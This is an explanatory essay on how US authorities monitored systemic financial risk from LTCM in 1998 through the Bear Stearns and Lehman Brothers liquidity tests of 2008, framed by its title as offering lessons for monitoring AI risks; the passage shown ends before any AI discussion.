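# Monitoring systemic financial risk before and after the 2008 crisis, and its lessons for AI risks

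## How financial systems fail and what monitors look for

Systemic financial risk is the danger that trouble at some firms or in some markets stops the whole financial system from working. When that happens, households and businesses that had no part in the original trouble cannot borrow, and some cut spending or close. Central banks, finance ministries and regulators therefore monitor the system by collecting figures on what financial firms own and owe and trying to judge where a loss would spread.

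The United States did little monitoring of systemic financial risk before the crisis of 2007 to 2009. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008 and the insurer AIG nearly followed, officials had to judge which other firms could fail, using data and methods put together in days. After the crisis, the country introduced annual stress tests of large banks, an Office of Financial Research and regular stability reports. Their first major test was the market turmoil of March 2020. Governments and outside evaluators now have a similar job with advanced AI, where risks change within weeks or months, and they can look to financial monitoring for methods that worked and methods that failed.

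### Capital, leverage and cash

A financial firm pays for its assets (loans, bonds, shares) partly with its owners' money, called capital, and mostly with borrowed money. Capital is the difference between what the firm owns and what it owes, not a reserve of cash. It absorbs losses because the owners, unlike the lenders, have no right to repayment. A bank's capital ratio is its capital divided by its assets, usually after weighting the assets by risk. Leverage, the assets held per dollar of capital, is roughly the inverse of this ratio. A firm with $100 of assets and $4 of capital has leverage of 25 to 1, and a 4 percent loss on its assets wipes out its capital.

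Several large American firms had less capital relative to their assets than that. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission put the leverage of the five major investment banks in 2007 as high as 40 to 1 by one measure. At that level, the commission calculated in a passage quoted in Slate's *Hock Around the Clock*, a fall of less than 3 percent in asset values could ruin a firm. Leverage at Citigroup, a commercial bank, rose from 18 to 1 in 2000 to 32 to 1 at the end of 2007. Some borrowing did not show in published accounts because firms held it in separate entities off their balance sheets or adjusted their accounts before publishing them.

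A firm is insolvent when it owes more than its assets are worth. A solvent firm can still fail if it cannot turn its assets into cash by the time a payment falls due. Banks always face this second danger because they borrow for short periods and lend for long ones. A bank owes its depositors cash on demand and holds mortgages that are repaid over decades, which works as long as few depositors want their money on the same day. In a run, depositors withdraw together because each fears being last. The bank pays in order of arrival, so even a depositor who thinks the loans are sound has good reason to withdraw early if others are withdrawing.

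Government deposit insurance, in force from 1934, ended these panics among ordinary American account holders, but it covers deposits only up to a limit. The Yale economist Gary Gorton (2010) pointed out in *Questions and Answers about the Financial Crisis* that nobody can get an insured checking account for $100 million, and pension funds and large companies need somewhere to put sums like that overnight. Many of them lent the money through repos, in which the borrower sells the lender a bond and agrees to buy it back, often the next day, at a slightly higher price. The lender earns a little interest, can have the money back in the morning, and keeps the bond if the borrower fails.

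The lender also protects itself with a haircut, the part of the bond's value that it will not lend against. With a 2 percent haircut, a $100 bond secures a $98 loan. If the lender raises the haircut to 10 percent the next morning, the loan shrinks to $90 and the borrower has to find $8 at once, even if nothing has happened to the bond. A margin call similarly requires the borrower to hand over more cash or collateral after prices move or a clearing house (a firm that stands between buyers and sellers and guarantees their trades) raises its requirements.

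### A solvent firm ruined in two days

Suppose a firm holds $100 of bonds, which it bought with $4 of its own money, $60 borrowed overnight and $36 borrowed for several years. The bonds lose 2 percent, so the firm now owns $98 and owes $96. It is still solvent, and if its lenders stay, it can repay all of them.

But the firm has lost half its capital, and its leverage has jumped from 25 to 49. At an interest rate of 5 percent a year, the overnight lenders would together earn less than one cent by lending for another night. Suppose a third of them decline to renew and ask for their $20. The firm has no spare cash and must sell bonds by evening. Buyers who know this pay 5 percent less than the bonds would fetch in an unhurried sale, so the firm has to sell bonds worth $21.05 to raise $20. The next day, the remaining lenders look at what is left and ask for their $40.

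| | Bonds, at unhurried prices | Overnight loans | Longer loans | Own money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $100.00 | $60 | $36 | $4.00 |
| After the 2 percent loss | $98.00 | $60 | $36 | $2.00 |
| After the first lenders leave | $76.95 | $40 | $36 | $0.95 |
| After the rest leave | $34.84 | $0 | $36 | −$1.16 |

The original loss cost the firm $2, and the hurried selling cost it another $3.16. Any discount above about 3.2 percent would have made it insolvent. The second group of lenders had better reason to leave than the first, because the first group's departure had raised the firm's leverage to 81.

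Forced selling of this kind, called a fire sale, also hurts other firms because it pushes down the price of the bonds for everyone who holds them. Even if its lenders are calm, another firm with leverage of 25 to 1 must now value $100 of the same bonds at $95 if it uses the latest market price. The $5 loss is more than the $4 of its own money that it had invested in them.

A central bank can stop the sequence by acting as a lender of last resort and lending the first firm $60 against its bonds. But a loan can't fix insolvency. If the bonds had permanently lost 6 percent of their value, the firm would have owned $94 and owed $96, and a central bank loan would only have replaced one creditor with another. The firm would have needed new capital or had to close. In a panic, it is hard to tell whether a firm is insolvent or only short of cash, because nobody knows what price its bonds would fetch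 in calm conditions. Ten years after Lehman failed, *Financial Crisis* (2018), from the economics blog Money and Banking, still presented both the Federal Reserve's position that it had no legal way to save the firm and the economist Laurence Ball's finding that Lehman had ample collateral for a loan.

Gorton argues that this mechanism explains most of what happened in 2007 and 2008. Subprime mortgages, which are made to borrowers with weak credit, totaled about $1.2 trillion in 2007, compared with roughly $20 trillion for the traditional banking system and the shadow banking system (lending and borrowing outside regulated banks) combined. The mortgages began to go bad eight months before the panic of August 2007. Yet bonds backed by student loans, car loans and credit card debt fell in price too, which Gorton attributes to repo lenders withdrawing and borrowers selling whatever they had.

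ICMA, a trade association for the bond markets, objects that the model behind Gorton and Metrick's version of this account is badly calibrated. When the GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, interviewed regulators and market participants, some said that asset sales had set off downward price spirals, while others said they had generally not seen this. It is therefore unclear how much of the price collapse came from forced selling. There is less doubt that lenders withdrew. Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve during the crisis, recalled in *Monitoring the Financial System* (2013) that worried repo lenders sometimes raised their margins steeply but more often stopped lending altogether.

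### One firm and the whole system

Supervisors traditionally examined firms one at a time, an approach that Bernanke and others call microprudential. Such a supervisor would welcome a bank selling risky bonds and paying down debt after a loss. But if twenty banks do this in the same week, their bonds fall in price and all twenty are worse off. Macroprudential work addresses such threats to the stability of the whole system.

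Adding up the risks of individual firms does not measure the risk to the whole system, because firms are linked to each other and hold some of the same assets. Twenty banks can each hold a well-spread portfolio, but if it is the same portfolio, they will all get into trouble together. The inquiry commission found something close to this in the 2008 crisis. Officials had believed that risk was spread out when it was concentrated.

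### Why monitors track vulnerabilities

In the worked example, the 2 percent loss is the shock, the event that starts the trouble. The thin capital and the $60 of overnight debt are vulnerabilities, existing weaknesses that make trouble spread. Changing either vulnerability would have changed the outcome. With $10 of capital, the firm would have survived the same loss and run with $4.84 left. With only $10 of overnight debt, the hurried sales would have cost it 53 cents.

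Bernanke drew the same distinction between shocks, which he called "triggers", and the weaknesses that amplify them. He did so partly to answer the objection that monitoring was unlikely to work, since neither the Federal Reserve nor economists in general had predicted the crisis. He argued that shocks are inevitable, but that the weaknesses exist beforehand and people can look for them. He noted that when share prices fell in 2000 and 2001, the losses were widely spread and the financial system kept working, whereas mortgage losses a few years later fell on heavily indebted firms at the centre of the system and caused a panic.

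The Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in May, rests on this reasoning. It sorts vulnerabilities into four groups:

- asset prices that are high against earnings, rents or past norms
- heavy borrowing by businesses and households
- leverage inside the financial sector
- funding that investors can withdraw at short notice

The same document illustrates how badly people foresee shocks. The Federal Reserve regularly asks market contacts which risks worry them. None named an oil shock in autumn 2025, but 70 percent did in the survey of March and April 2026.

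Vulnerabilities change more slowly. The Federal Reserve's next report, in November 2026, kept the same four headings, according to *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), a news story in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The Fed's report put leverage at hedge funds, which are private investment funds for wealthy and institutional clients, at its highest since the data began in 2013. Leverage had already been close to a record six months earlier.

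Under this approach, a high reading can persist for years without a crisis, so it gives little idea of when to act, and people get used to it. The list of groups can also be incomplete. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that some risks are too new or too hard to quantify for its framework to capture, and Bernanke noted that financial activity tends to move from closely regulated firms to lightly regulated ones, where the data are worse. He also thought that long calm periods may encourage risk-taking, in which case vulnerabilities grow fastest when people are least interested in monitoring them.

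### Who did what in 2008

Four American authorities mattered most in the events of that year. The Federal Reserve Board in Washington, which governs the central bank, supervised the companies that own banks, could set standards for mortgage lending, and could lend in an emergency. In March 2008, during the run on the investment bank Bear Stearns, the Federal Reserve lent directly to firms other than banks for the first time since the Great Depression. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, one of twelve regional reserve banks, traded in financial markets on the central bank's behalf and helped supervise Citigroup.

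Unlike the central bank, which could only lend, the Treasury (the finance ministry) could supply capital, but it first needed money from Congress. Congress approved the funds on October 3, 2008, and within about three months the Treasury had put $250 billion into more than 200 financial firms. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates securities markets, then also oversaw the big investment banks. It could have made them hold more capital, but it had no money to lend them.

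None of the four had a legal duty to monitor the whole financial system. In 2010, Congress gave that duty to a committee of regulators, the Financial Stability Oversight Council.

### Four questions for each episode

Monitoring can fail at several points between a weakness in the system and a decision to address it. Four questions help identify where it failed in a particular case.

1. Did officials have the data?
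2. Did anyone warn in time?
3. Could officials analyse the situation at the speed of events?
4. Did they have the power and the means to act?

The data available in 2008 often lacked the necessary detail. Bernanke recalled that national figures accurately showed how fast mortgage borrowing was growing, but not how far lending standards had dropped. The Federal Reserve also had very limited information on how much investors were borrowing from securities dealers. Gorton goes further, arguing that only people who worked in the markets saw the panic of 2007.

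People dispute whether anyone warned of the crisis in time. The inquiry commission concluded that it was avoidable and that people in charge had ignored or discounted warning signs, such as the explosion of risky mortgages and the growth of repo, but Bernanke remarked that hardly anybody predicted it. Both can be right, since the commission also found that senior officials knew of a debate about a housing bubble but did not see that its bursting could threaten the entire system. A warning about house prices described only a possible shock, and to be of much use it also needed to include information about who had borrowed overnight against the mortgages.

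A correct figure can also come too late to help. Capital ratios are backward-looking, as Bernanke said, and slow to show a sudden change. Days before Bear Stearns collapsed in March 2008, the SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, said he was comfortable with the capital cushions of the big investment banks. The firm in the table above also had positive capital, properly measured, two days before it was ruined.

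The commission rejected the defence that regulators had lacked power. In its view they had ample authority in many areas and chose not to use it, and they could have asked for it where they had none. The commission was judging in hindsight, and its view fits the years before the crisis better than the autumn of 2008, when the Treasury had to wait for Congress. Money and Banking lists willingness to act separately from knowledge, authority and resources, which seems right, given how much authority went unused. Regulators can also lose authority they once had. In 2008 the Treasury stopped a run on money market funds, which hold short-term debt and let savers withdraw on demand, by guaranteeing investors' holdings. Bernanke called that power critical, but the Treasury no longer had it by 2013.

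## Monitoring before the crisis, 1998 to 2007

Several American authorities monitored parts of the financial system before the crisis, but none was responsible for all of it. They learned how much they were missing in September 1998, when the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) came within days of default.

### Long-Term Capital Management

LTCM's partners included two Nobel laureates and a former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve Board. The fund looked for similar securities whose prices had drifted apart and bet, mostly with borrowed money, that the gap would close. The strategy earned its investors about 40 percent a year in 1995 and 1996. At the end of 1997, LTCM returned $2.7 billion to them without reducing its positions, which raised its leverage.

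In August 1998 Russia devalued the rouble and suspended payments on its debt. Investors around the world sold whatever looked risky or hard to sell, which widened the price gaps that LTCM had bet would narrow. The fund had spread its money over many countries, but it was making much the same bet in all of them. It lost $1.8 billion that month, according to *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), a report by the President's Working Group on Financial Markets. The group consisted of the heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets. The loss left LTCM with $2.3 billion of capital and more than $125 billion of assets, a leverage ratio above 54 to 1. On September 23, fourteen firms that had dealt with LTCM agreed to invest about $3.6 billion in exchange for 90 percent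 of the fund. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York hosted the talks but contributed no money.

Estimates in GAO's *Long-Term Capital Management* (1999) put the big creditors' likely losses from an LTCM default at $300 million to $500 million per firm, too little to ruin any of them. Federal Reserve officials were afraid of a fire sale, because LTCM had about 20,000 transactions outstanding and its creditors would all have been selling collateral and replacing contracts at once, in markets already in turmoil.

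Each regulator had some information about the fund. The CFTC had its accounts for 1997, which showed leverage of 28 to 1 and derivatives (contracts whose value depends on the price of something else) with a face value of more than $1 trillion. But the CFTC received over 1,000 such statements a year, checked them for breaches of its rules, and had no power to judge whether a fund was sound. The SEC had a quarterly list of the shares LTCM held. When it heard of trouble in August 1998 and questioned the securities firms it regulated, it found that any dealings with LTCM were in affiliates outside its authority. At four major firms, the share of assets outside the regulated business had grown from 22 percent in 1994 to 41 percent in 1998. The Federal Reserve had asked large banks about hedge funds the previous winter, but its examiners did not check the banks' answers at the time, which suggested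 that their controls were adequate.

None of the regulators thought their information important enough to pass on to the others. Sharing it might not have helped much, because they measured exposures net of collateral. A bank that had lent LTCM $100 against $100 of bonds counted its exposure as zero, so the fund did not appear among any firm's largest exposures. Net exposure measures what a bank would lose if the bonds kept their price, but their price would fall in a fire sale. GAO thought regulators would have been more likely to notice the danger if they had added up gross exposures across banks and securities firms.

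Officials had also trusted the lenders to do the monitoring. Days before federal officials visited LTCM, Alan Greenspan, the Federal Reserve's chairman, told Congress that hedge funds were "strongly regulated by those who lend the money". But the lenders had settled for bare balance sheets because they respected LTCM's partners and found its business profitable. *What Were They Thinking?* (Golub, Kaya and Reay, 2015), a study of the Federal Reserve's internal records, quotes a governor who complained that reporters phoning him knew more about LTCM than he did.

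### Divided supervision after LTCM

Lenders tightened their terms for hedge funds, and regulators gave their examiners new guidance. Proposals that needed legislation were less successful. GAO wanted lawmakers to consider letting the SEC and the CFTC examine securities firms' affiliates, set capital rules for them and punish breaches. The Working Group asked only for the power to collect and verify information, and Greenspan declined to endorse even that. The group did not propose regulating hedge funds directly, which it thought could drive them offshore, as American Banker's *Clinton Panel* reported. Congress granted neither the powers GAO suggested nor those the group requested. In 2000 it instead loosened oversight, following the group's advice to exempt custom-made derivatives from federal regulation.

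The Working Group had warned that "even painful lessons recede from memory with time". After a meeting and a conference call in 1998, the Federal Open Market Committee, the Federal Reserve's rate-setting body, mentioned LTCM only twice in its meetings up to the end of 2006, both times in passing. Golub and colleagues also searched 14,253 Federal Reserve documents from 1998 to 2008 and found mentions of LTCM in twelve.

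The SEC began monitoring whole investment banks in 2004, through a voluntary programme. European Union rules required foreign investment banks to have a supervisor for the entire group, and the American firms preferred the SEC to a European agency. Five joined: Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley. They gave the SEC access to their parent companies' books and reported regularly on capital and cash. In return, their regulated trading businesses could use their own risk models to calculate how much capital they needed. By late September 2008, none of the five was still an independent investment bank under SEC supervision. The SEC closed the programme that month, and its chairman conceded that voluntary regulation did not work.

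Four of these five firms were already highly leveraged in 1998, six years before the programme began. GAO's figures for that year put their leverage between 22 to 1 and 34 to 1, compared with 28 to 1 for LTCM. A popular account blames the programme for the firms' high leverage, but it is fairer to say that the SEC gained access to highly leveraged firms and then did not bring their leverage down.

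Banks had several federal supervisors, including the Federal Reserve. Barr reported in *Fed takes a flogging in FCIC report* (2011) that the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission blamed Greenspan for refusing to enforce rules that could have prevented some of the worst subprime abuses. The heads of the main agencies met only in the Working Group, which in February 2007 was still relying mainly on creditors and investors to restrain hedge funds.

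Some foreign central banks were already publishing regular reviews of the stability of the whole financial system. The Bank of England had done so since 1996 and Sweden's central bank since 1997, while the Federal Reserve had no equivalent. In 2006 the Bank of England's list of vulnerabilities included unusually low rewards for taking risk, household debt, and the growth of large and complex financial firms. The list was good, but a separate agency supervised British banks, and in September 2007 depositors ran on one of them, the mortgage lender Northern Rock.

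### The stress test of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

One American agency, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), ran a regular stress test before the crisis, with capital requirements attached. A 1992 law created OFHEO to supervise Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and required it to test whether their capital would last through ten bad years. Both were shareholder-owned companies chartered by Congress. They bought mortgages from lenders and either kept them or turned them into bonds whose payments they guaranteed. By mid-2008 they owned or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of home loans.

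OFHEO took almost a decade to finish the rule, which was widely admired when it came into force in 2002. Joseph Stiglitz and two co-authors, writing in a Fannie Mae series, concluded that a firm that met the standard had an "effectively zero" risk of insolvency. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac both reported more than enough capital in all 24 quarters that the rule applied, although Fannie Mae's corrected accounts later showed that it had only just met the standard in 2003. In September 2008 the government treated both firms as insolvent and took control of them, and the Treasury eventually gave them $187.5 billion. Frame, Gerardi and Willen rebuilt part of the test in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (2015) to find out what had gone wrong.

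The test had four steps:

1. OFHEO used a statistical model to estimate how likely mortgages were to default or be repaid early in each quarter. The inputs included the loan's age, its size relative to the value of the home, and the probability that the borrower now owed more than the home was worth.
2. It adjusted the model to bear a reasonable relation to a bad historical case, the losses on loans from 1983 and 1984 in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Oklahoma.
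3. It ran the firms' current mortgages through the model for ten years. House prices followed the path they had taken in Texas and three neighbouring states from 1984 to 1993. One run had sharply rising interest rates and another sharply falling ones.
4. It projected the firms' income and losses for each of the 40 quarters and worked out the capital they would need to stay solvent throughout, then added 30 percent for management and operational risks.

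Frame and colleagues repeated the exercise for 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, about three quarters of the firms' business, with loan records from a commercial database.

OFHEO estimated its model on mortgages from 1979 to 1997 and never updated the estimates. In data from before 2000, a borrower with a down payment of less than 10 percent was about four times as likely to default as one with a down payment of more than 40 percent. By the end of 2008, such a borrower was 16 times as likely to default. To separate the effect of the outdated estimates from that of the choice of scenario, Frame and colleagues ran the old model with actual house prices and interest rates. At the end of 2007, its forecast for defaults over two years was still about 0.5 percent, while the true rate was about 2 percent.

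Re-estimating the model each quarter on the latest seven years of data, which OFHEO could have done at the time, roughly halved the forecast errors during the housing bust. Adding local unemployment and county house prices improved the forecasts further. Credit scores and loan documentation, which popular accounts of the crisis emphasize, made little difference for these mortgages.

The table gives the losses each version of the model would have projected under OFHEO's scenario, net of fee income, as a share of the mortgages. The legal minimum capital for this risk was 0.45 percent.

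| Version of the model | Net losses first appear | Losses pass the legal minimum | Losses when the government took over |
|---|---|---|---|
| OFHEO's original | Early 2008 | Third quarter of 2008 | 0.51% |
| Re-estimated each quarter | First quarter of 2007 | Fourth quarter of 2007 | 1.7% |
| Re-estimated, with more variables | Third quarter of 2006 | Second quarter of 2007 | About 3.7% |

Routine maintenance would therefore have raised the alarm three quarters earlier, and a better model five quarters earlier.

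The house-price scenario was also too mild. In it, prices rose by 2 percent over the first ten quarters, just when new loans are increasingly likely to default, and then fell 11 percent from their peak, compared with 18 percent in the actual bust. With the actual path of prices, the best version of the model shows too little capital in the third quarter of 2006, two years before the takeover. Nobody could have known that path in 2006, so this is a weaker criticism of OFHEO than the stale parameters. Frame and colleagues criticise the initial rise but do not blame OFHEO for failing to foresee the depth of the fall, since a test harsh enough to prevent every failure could cost more than it saved.

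OFHEO tested only the mortgages that the firms already had, a flaw that neither better data nor a harsher scenario could fix. More than half of the firms' mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007. Even in the improved test with the real crash as its scenario, both firms pass for most of the period. Taken literally, the results imply that the firms could have survived the same crash two years earlier with no capital at all, which Frame and colleagues find implausible. GAO had advised OFHEO in 2002 to leave future business out of the test because any assumption about it would be speculative.

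The law required OFHEO to describe the test in enough detail for anyone to apply it, so OFHEO published every equation and parameter. After that, any substantial change required a new round of public comment and clearance by other agencies, so OFHEO left the model alone. The firms could plan their capital around the published model, but they could also take risks that it measured badly. The current dispute over publishing the models for bank stress tests involves the same trade-off.

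OFHEO was also politically weak. It needed money from Congress every year, and the two firms spent $172.4 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007. After OFHEO began investigating Fannie Mae's accounts, an early version of the agency's 2005 budget withheld funds until the government replaced OFHEO's director. Frame and colleagues think this pressure would have made staff reluctant to propose changes that hurt the firms.

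An earlier warning might not have saved Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. To meet a sudden jump in required capital, they would have had to sell large amounts of new shares, charge higher fees or buy fewer mortgages. Doing that in 2007 would have made mortgages harder to get while house prices were falling, and could have worsened the crisis.

### Two warnings at Jackson Hole

Some economists had worked out how a crisis might develop without modeling mortgage defaults. In 2003, Claudio Borio and William White of the Bank for International Settlements, an institution owned by central banks, presented *Whither Monetary and Financial Stability?* at the Federal Reserve's annual conference in Jackson Hole, Wyoming.

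Borio and White's argument started from central banks' success in controlling inflation. When people expect stable prices, a boom may at first push up borrowing and the prices of houses and shares while doing little to wages and consumer prices. A central bank that looks mainly at inflation then sees no reason to raise interest rates, and the boom continues until it collapses. They recommended watching for periods when credit and asset prices both grew unusually fast. They wanted banks to build up capital in good years, and thought central banks might sometimes have to raise interest rates even when inflation was low.

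Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, spoke at the same conference two years later. His paper, *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?* (2005), started from how investment managers are paid. They gained a lot from good results, lost much less from bad ones, and had to keep up with their rivals. This encouraged them to take risks that bring in a steady income but very occasionally cause a huge loss, such as selling insurance against companies' defaults. A manager who does this can look skilful for years. Managers also had a reason to copy their rivals, because one who fails along with everyone else is less likely to lose the job.

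Banks had sold many of their loans, but Rajan pointed out that they often kept some of the riskiest parts and had promised to supply cash if markets dried up. He warned that if people came to doubt the banks themselves, banks could stop lending to each other and a full crisis could follow. Donald Kohn, a Federal Reserve governor, defended the view that financial innovation had made the system more resilient, and Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury Secretary, rejected the paper's premise.

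Neither warning gave a date or named firms, so an official who believed both would still have had to find out who held the risks. But both described vulnerabilities rather than shocks, and central bankers heard them in person.

### The Federal Reserve's committee on housing

The Federal Open Market Committee had its longest pre-crisis discussion of housing in June 2005, two months before Rajan's talk. Staff economists disagreed about whether there was a bubble. Joshua Gallin compared house prices with rents and thought houses might be overvalued by as much as 20 percent, while Richard Peach thought sound economic reasons could explain the prices. Andreas Lehnert argued that rising prices had given owners more equity and so made their mortgages safer. That was true while prices held up, but the extra equity would disappear if they fell, as Gallin worried they might.

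Committee members were just as divided. Jack Guynn, head of the Atlanta reserve bank, reported that his bank's supervisory staff saw parts of the Florida market as "an accident waiting to happen". William Poole of St. Louis suggested, half-jokingly, that houses were too cheap. Susan Bies, a governor, noted that adjustable-rate mortgages had risen from 16 to 50 percent of new loans in a year. She also asked where market discipline would come from if lenders could sell unusual mortgages to investors. By the second day she too was "not overly concerned", because banks had record profits and plenty of capital.

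The members discussed housing at length again in December 2006, with Ben Bernanke now chair. Bies warned that investors were finding more risk in privately issued mortgage bonds than they had expected. She also mentioned collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), securities made by pooling other debts, often including the riskier parts of mortgage bonds. Bernanke summed up the majority view that the economy ran on two tracks. Even if housing did badly, he noted, it made up only about 15 percent of the economy.

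This was reasonable as a statement about output and jobs, but it left out the financial firms that had borrowed against mortgages. Through these firms, a loss in a small part of the economy could reach all of it. Golub and colleagues found that references to subprime mortgages and CDOs were rare in the committee's transcripts until 2007, when they jumped. Even at the meeting of August 7, 2007, two days before the panic in money markets began, Bernanke thought the markets would probably stabilise.

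The sociologists Fligstein, Brundage and Schultz blame the committee's way of thinking for its failure to see the crisis. *Why the Federal Reserve Failed to See the Financial Crisis of 2008*, the working-paper version of their *Seeing Like the Fed* (2017), analyses transcripts from 2000 to 2008 with topic modelling, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. Macroeconomics, the study of totals such as output, employment and inflation, dominated the conversation throughout. Members discussed housing, subprime lending and the securities built from mortgages as separate subjects and never joined them into one account. Even after Lehman failed, they showed surprisingly little awareness that a severe crisis was under way.

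Bernanke's figures of 15 and 85 percent fit this explanation well, but a remark Bies made in December 2006 is harder to reconcile with it. She connected weak mortgages, CDOs and leverage, so macroeconomic training did not prevent at least one member from seeing the link. An explanation still has to account for why nobody followed up on her remark.

Golub and colleagues put more weight on the Federal Reserve's own assumptions and routines. They found no evidence in the documents that the financial industry had captured the Fed, though they admit that public records would be unlikely to reveal it. In their account, the Fed firmly assumed that interest rates should target inflation, that self-interest would generally keep investors from building up dangerous risks, and that the central bank could deal with a bubble after it burst. Its established routines then weakened the effect of dissent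 and of events that contradicted these assumptions, such as the near-collapse of LTCM.

Both explanations rely heavily on the transcripts of a committee that spent most of its time on inflation and growth because its main job was to set interest rates. This limitation would matter more if the Federal Reserve had been studying the problem elsewhere, but it published little on the subject. A few of its roughly 500 economists did useful work. In 2004 Michael Gibson, on the Board's research staff, pointed out that CDOs were vulnerable to a downturn in which many borrowers defaulted together. But Golub and colleagues found only two to four articles, speeches or testimonies a year on securitisation, mortgage bonds or subprime lending between 2002 and 2004, and about five to seven a year in 2005 and 2006. The Federal Reserve was publishing well over a thousand documents a year at the time.

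## Bear Stearns and Lehman: improvised liquidity tests in 2008

Under the SEC's voluntary programme, each of the five big investment banks had to hold enough cash to last a year without new unsecured borrowing and without selling a substantial part of its assets. The rule covered only the loss of unsecured borrowing, so it assumed that repo lenders would keep lending.

That assumption was reasonable because haircuts protected repo lenders, and a 2005 change to bankruptcy law let them sell a failed borrower's bonds at once. *The Fed and Lehman Brothers* (Ball 2016) explains that investment banks considered repo stable funding because these lenders had little to fear. In March 2008 Bear Stearns's repo lenders left anyway. The fund manager Fidelity withdrew its entire repo line in the week before the firm collapsed. Ball finds the lenders' reasons not entirely clear. One likely reason is that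 a money market fund wants its cash back in the morning and doesn't want to have to sell a mortgage bond in a falling market.

The Federal Reserve made an emergency loan to Bear Stearns on March 14. Two days later it authorised a $29 billion loan to Maiden Lane, a new company that bought $30 billion of Bear Stearns's hard-to-sell assets so that JPMorgan Chase would buy the rest of the firm. The SEC's inspector general later found that SEC staff had known about Bear Stearns's high leverage, large holdings of mortgage securities and poor risk management, but had not made the firm change. Officials were surprised by how fast a firm in that condition could lose its secured funding.

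### Officials inside the investment banks

The day after the Bear Stearns weekend, the SEC and the New York Fed sent teams into Lehman Brothers. The heads of all the main agencies thought Lehman was the firm most likely to fail next. It had leverage of 31 to 1, large investments in property and heavy short-term debts. The fullest account of what the teams did is *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* (Valukas, 2010), which Valukas, a lawyer, wrote for the court handling Lehman's bankruptcy.

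The New York Fed's analysts received Lehman's cash and capital figures in real time and sent their superiors daily reports on the firm's borrowing, its share price, the demands of the banks that settled its trades, and the day's press stories. Others at the New York Fed gathered information by telephone. On March 19 Brian Peters quietly called the rating agency Standard & Poor's to check a rumour that it might mark down firms for using the Fed's new loans. He told colleagues in *Meeting with Lehman Treasurer* (2008) that the agency would not.

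The New York Fed was there because of those loans. After Bear Stearns, it had opened the Primary Dealer Credit Facility (PDCF), which lent to investment banks overnight against collateral, and it wanted to know its potential borrowers. The SEC remained Lehman's supervisor. New York Fed officials told Valukas that SEC staff were too few and lacked the necessary skills. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, replied that the Fed and the Treasury kept hiring its staff away.

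The SEC and the Fed did not sign an agreement to share information until July 7, nearly four months after the teams arrived, and even then each had to share only what the other requested. According to Bernanke, one difficulty was whether the SEC could use the Fed's information to open an investigation. The SEC refused to hand over two reviews that compared the investment banks' commercial property and cash positions, later explaining that they were still drafts. The New York Fed's staff also saw no duty to volunteer what they knew.

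### How the New York Fed tested for a run

The SEC left it to the New York Fed to design harsher tests of whether the investment banks could survive a run. By May 12 its analysts had put Lehman through two scenarios, "Bear Stearns" and "Bear Stearns Light", and Lehman failed both. According to Valukas, Lehman would have needed another $84 billion to survive the first and $15 billion to survive the second. Ball cites the same analysis but gives a shortfall of $67 billion for the "Bear Stearns" scenario, with Lehman starting with $37 billion of cash and losing $104 billion.

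The agencies then asked the firms to analyse a severe shock that was milder than the Bear Stearns case. The SEC and New York Fed's *Joint Request from SEC and FRBNY* (2008), dated May 20, ruled out any reliance on the Federal Reserve's new lending. The assumptions for the resulting comparison of firms appear in the New York Fed's *Primary Dealer Monitoring* (2008), dated June 25. The calculation had four steps:

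1. Assume that nobody renews any of the firm's unsecured funding.
2. Sort its repo by the quality of the collateral. Lenders against Treasury bonds and other securities that the Fed accepts in its ordinary operations all stay. Lenders withdraw 20 percent of the repo on other liquid assets, 50 percent on less liquid assets and 100 percent on illiquid assets.
3. Add other losses of cash. Hedge funds and other clients withdraw half of the free cash they keep with the firm. The firm pays everything due on its derivatives but receives only 90 percent of what others owe it. Analysts estimated some items, such as promised loans, separately for each firm.
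4. Compare the total with the cash and bank credit lines available to the firm.

The following invented firm has $60 billion of cash and, for simplicity, none of the losses in step 3.

| Source of funding | Amount | Share withdrawn | Cash lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsecured borrowing | $30 billion | 100% | $30 billion |
| Repo on liquid assets | $100 billion | 20% | $20 billion |
| Repo on less liquid assets | $60 billion | 50% | $30 billion |
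| Repo on illiquid assets | $20 billion | 100% | $20 billion |
| Total | $210 billion | | $100 billion |

The firm loses $100 billion in cash and is $40 billion short. Its $20 billion of repo on illiquid assets drains as much cash as its $100 billion of repo on liquid assets, so it could halve the shortage by replacing the illiquid repo with longer loans.

The result depends heavily on the assumed percentages, which were partly guesswork because Bear Stearns was the first of the big investment banks to suffer such a run. If half of the lenders against liquid assets left instead of a fifth, the shortage would grow from $40 billion to $70 billion. Even so, the test corrected the main error in the SEC's rule by assuming that secured lenders could leave. The analysts built it within about three months of Bear Stearns's collapse.

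### Lehman's results and the response

Lehman and Merrill Lynch did worst of the four remaining investment banks. The New York Fed's *Liquidity Stress Analysis* traced Lehman's weakness to overnight commercial paper (short-term unsecured debt) and overnight repo on less liquid assets. The repo that lenders might not renew equaled 62 percent of the cash Lehman could call on, compared with the analysts' benchmark of 33 percent. A credit-rating downgrade would also have forced Lehman to hand over significant collateral. The staff concluded that Lehman should improve its liquidity by $15 billion by borrowing for longer, selling assets or holding more cash. Ball puts the shortage in the June test at $18 billion.

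Lehman passed its own liquidity tests. In July it told the two agencies that it would come through a crisis with $13.1 billion to spare, on assumptions that Valukas describes as similar to theirs. Lehman Brothers' *Liquidity Stress Scenario Analysis* (2008), from April, assumed that the firm would lose all its funding at once but could still pledge assets to the Federal Reserve, an option that the agencies' request of May 20 ruled out.

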